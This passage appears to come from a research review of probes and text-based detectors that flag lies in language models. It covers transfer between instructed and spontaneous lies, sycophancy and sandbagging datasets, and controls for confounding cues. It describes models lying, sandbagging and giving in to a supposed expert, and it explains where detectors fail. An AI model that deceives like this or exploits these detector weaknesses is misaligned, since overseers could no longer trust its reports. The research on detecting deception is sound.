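If the wording of a reply reveals the lie, a detector that uses only words should also do well. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* compares detectors with different amounts of access to four models. The researchers trained the detectors on instructed lies from Liars' Bench about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The detector with the least access received only word counts from the user's question and the model's reply. The one with the most access also received token probabilities and activations from six layers. None received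 the text of the system prompt.

The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts. The first two rows are results for one size of detector, and the others are averages over five sizes. Dashes mark datasets that Liars' Bench does not have for that model.

| | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of lie, words only | 0.866 | 0.832 | 0.777 | 0.914 |
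| Same kind of lie, full access | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Game of convincing the user, full access | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions, full access | 0.492 | 0.743 | 0.471 | – |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge, full access | 0.559 | 0.870 | 0.678 | – |
| Same dataset, only replies that deny knowledge, full access | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.689 | – |

A classifier that uses only word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.91, even though no statement appears in both the training and the test data. Lies often require invention, which may make their vocabulary distinctive. In one example, Llama calls Bishkek a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine.

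Full access to the activations adds between 0.08 and 0.21 over word counts, but some of that gain may not come from deception. The activations reflect the system prompt that told the model to lie, while the word counts exclude it. The researchers suggest that the detectors partly learn the instruction to lie. This would help explain why the average AUROC falls from 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training to 0.67 on other kinds.

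More training data made the problem slightly worse. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC of detectors that use activations by about 0.05 or more on familiar lies, but lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 on new ones. AUROC on new lies fell in seven of the 11 combinations of model and dataset and rose in four. Detectors without activations improved slightly on new lies. One would expect this if a probe with access to thousands of dimensions keeps fitting details specific to its training set.

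The models wrote their own replies here, and they did not all fail in the same way. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, the detectors were near chance for Llama and Mistral but reached 0.743 for Qwen. On denials of knowledge, Qwen's 0.870 looks like real transfer until one checks how far the wording alone would go. A rule that flags some replies and not others has an AUROC of

½ + (share of lies flagged − share of honest replies flagged)/2

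On this dataset, the detector does no better in either model than a rule that flags every reply denying knowledge of the answer. In Qwen's data, 540 of 571 lies are such denials, compared with 47 of 2,000 honest replies, so the rule scores 0.96 and the detector 0.870. In Mistral's data, all 697 lies are denials, but so are 1,073 of 1,661 honest replies, so the rule scores only 0.68, the same as the detector.

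Wording does not explain everything, however. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of trained probe at two depths of the same Mistral model. On denials of hazardous knowledge, 11 of the 12 AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe that responded only to denials, and treated them all as honest, would score 0.32 on these replies. Those 11 scored lower, so they must also have responded to some other difference that led them to rate lies as more honest than truthful replies.

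Probes trained on half of the dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, so the information needed to rank the replies correctly was present. Moustafa and colleagues had trained their other probes on a different mixture of lies than the audit study, whose detectors scored 0.678 on the same model. Changing the lies used for training can therefore reverse the ranking even when the model stays the same.

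### Why poor transfer does not rule out a general direction

In the example with c and d, the model had a deception feature all along. Training on both datasets together would have found it, because only a probe with w_d larger than w_c can rank the lies correctly in both. So when a probe fails on a new kind of lie, it may be only because its training data were too narrow.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument and give the best evidence for it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They then added two less familiar kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a neutrally worded science question, then saw the same question from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the expert's answer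 as a lie. In the other dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements the unexpected ones, so the researchers labelled those as lies.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual datasets. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe, so at least one direction works for all of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, and its probes failed on the same two datasets. The two models belong to the same family and were given the same prewritten statements in most of the datasets, so the earlier objection applies to their agreement too.

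The labels in the pretence dataset are also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, and under that definition the true statements would be honest. A probe trained on the researchers' labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which would be 0.72 with the labels reversed. The sycophancy result does not have this problem, and it is more relevant because nobody asks the model to lie.

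To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in transfer. A version that weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A is the probe being tested, w_B is a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B separates those data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow those of w_B will too, so the near-perfect prediction is less surprising than it looks. The prediction also requires labelled examples of the new lie to train w_B. The result is still a useful warning that two directions with a cosine near zero can rank replies in nearly the same way.

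The success of joint training also has a less favourable explanation. Suppose one direction picks up a cue in the first dataset and another picks up an unrelated cue in the second. If activations along each direction vary little in the other dataset, the sum of the two directions separates the classes in both. A space of 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for such a sum, which would be general only in that it covers every dataset used in training.

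A steering experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model fits that explanation. Most directions specific to one kind of statement made correct answers slightly more likely relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction made them less likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. They also note that the experiment used factual questions, which favour directions learned from facts.

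In a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues left one of six datasets out of the joint training on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on the other five averaged 0.850 on the omitted dataset, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on only one. Without the denials of hazardous knowledge, the average was 0.915. The jointly trained probes therefore picked up something that carried over to unfamiliar data, although several of the datasets contain instructions to deceive and may share that cue. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide similar support in three model families, where probes trained on a broad set of transcripts also worked on tests unlike the training data.

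More varied data does not always produce a better detector. When Al Zami and colleagues built their persona direction from ten groups of role-play questions, its average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.911 for the best single group. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)*, the study of 2,000 probes whose results depended mostly on the system prompt, also supports using specialised detectors. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results.

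### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

Yoo and Skapars looked for a general signal inside a probe trained only on role-play. They reduced Llama-3.1-8B's activations to 100 principal components, then searched for a small set of components that made the role-play probe work best on another dataset. They still fit every weight on the role-play data, but used labels from the other dataset to choose which components to keep.

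With about 15 components, AUROC on a set of insider-trading reports rose from 0.706 to 0.929, close to the 0.936 of a probe trained on those reports. With about 14, AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. The components that mattered most to the original role-play probe did not transfer, which supports the idea that the probe had mixed a more general signal with cues from its own dataset.

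The search could also succeed partly by chance. Even if the role-play weights had nothing to do with sandbagging, about half of the components would point the right way, and a search guided by sandbagging labels would keep the most useful of those. Testing on held-out examples does not remove this advantage. Repeating the search with a probe for something unrelated, such as the topic of a dialogue, would show how much of the gain is specific to deception.

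A second method used no labels from the new dataset. A language model read the examples at either end of each component and judged whether the component described a general contrast or a detail of the role-play. The 19 components it rated highest scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but 0.662 on sandbagging. So the general part of the signal could be partly recognised in advance for insider trading, but hardly at all for sandbagging.

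### Instructed and spontaneous lies in one model

Luikham's comparison on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct addresses the instruction cue more directly. The model wrote all the replies. The system prompt determined their labels in the instructed set, and another language model judged them in the spontaneous set.

A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed ones. It could not have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, because its training data contained none. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89.3% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. One would expect this asymmetry if instructed data contain both a deception signal and an easier cue, while spontaneous data contain mainly the signal. Luikham offers the related explanation that noisier labels in the spontaneous set kept the probe from relying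 on details of the setting.

The probes trained on instructed lies had more trouble identifying the kind of deception. When classifying the spontaneous set into fabrication, omission and honesty, they correctly classified only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. The asymmetry was reversed for steering, where directions from instructed lies were generally better at changing behaviour in the other setting than directions from spontaneous lies. A direction that includes the instruction may therefore be worse for detecting deception but better for controlling it.

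These results are good evidence that the two kinds of lie share a signal in this model. The evidence would be stronger if each scenario had produced equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, because some scenarios may elicit deception more often than others, and a probe could learn to recognise those scenarios. GPT-5 mini also generated all of the scenarios, so they may resemble one another.

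### Controls that separate the two readings

Five controls would help show whether agreement between models reflects deception or shared test data. Each removes a different cue, so a result that passes one still needs to be tested with the others.

A text-only baseline classifier should receive every word the model received, including the system prompt. The word-based detectors in the audit study and in Kumar's experiments did not receive all of this text, so neither measures how much a probe could gain from the instruction to lie. When models are instructed to lie, a complete text baseline would often be perfect, and in those cases a high probe score can't show whether the probe detects deception or a pattern in the test data.

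Researchers can compare lies and honest replies that use the same words. When Al Zami and colleagues did this, most of their persona direction's advantage disappeared. The questions should match too. The sycophancy pairs of Ying and colleagues come close, since both halves of a pair share a question and a description of the user, and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's reply.

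Each model should be tested on replies it wrote itself, and a second model should read the same transcripts to show how much can be detected from the text alone. The knowledge direction of Al Zami and colleagues scored 0.861 on the activations of a version of Llama trained to hide the user's gender, but only 0.629 when the original Llama read the same conversations. The informal test on five models only had models read text they had not written, so it could not measure this gap.

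Random directions used for comparison should come from the same procedure as the direction being tested. Al Zami and colleagues found that adding ten roles about knowledge raised their direction's average AUROC by 0.101, but adding ten random roles to random starting sets raised it by as much about one time in six. Luikham found that steering with directions from the two settings turned 97% and 86% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, but random directions of the same strength turned 35%, so the effect is much less specific than it would have looked without that comparison.

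Researchers can also measure a suspected cue and remove it. Kumar tested whether probes merely detect how uncertain a model is about its next word. Removing the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict changed AUROC by at most 0.004 across 12 tests on Gemma 3, so uncertainty did not explain the probes' performance. This method works only for cues that someone has thought of.

The cleanest data would contain honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt, with no instruction to lie, so that the instruction, role and scenario could not serve as cues. DeLeeuw's repeated sampling comes closer to this, but it pooled several scenarios, and some of its labels did not measure lying. Uninstructed lies are also hard to collect. Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the supposed expert on only 8.5% of the science questions, and a Qwen model that Nyoma put under social pressure gave in on one of 27 facts.
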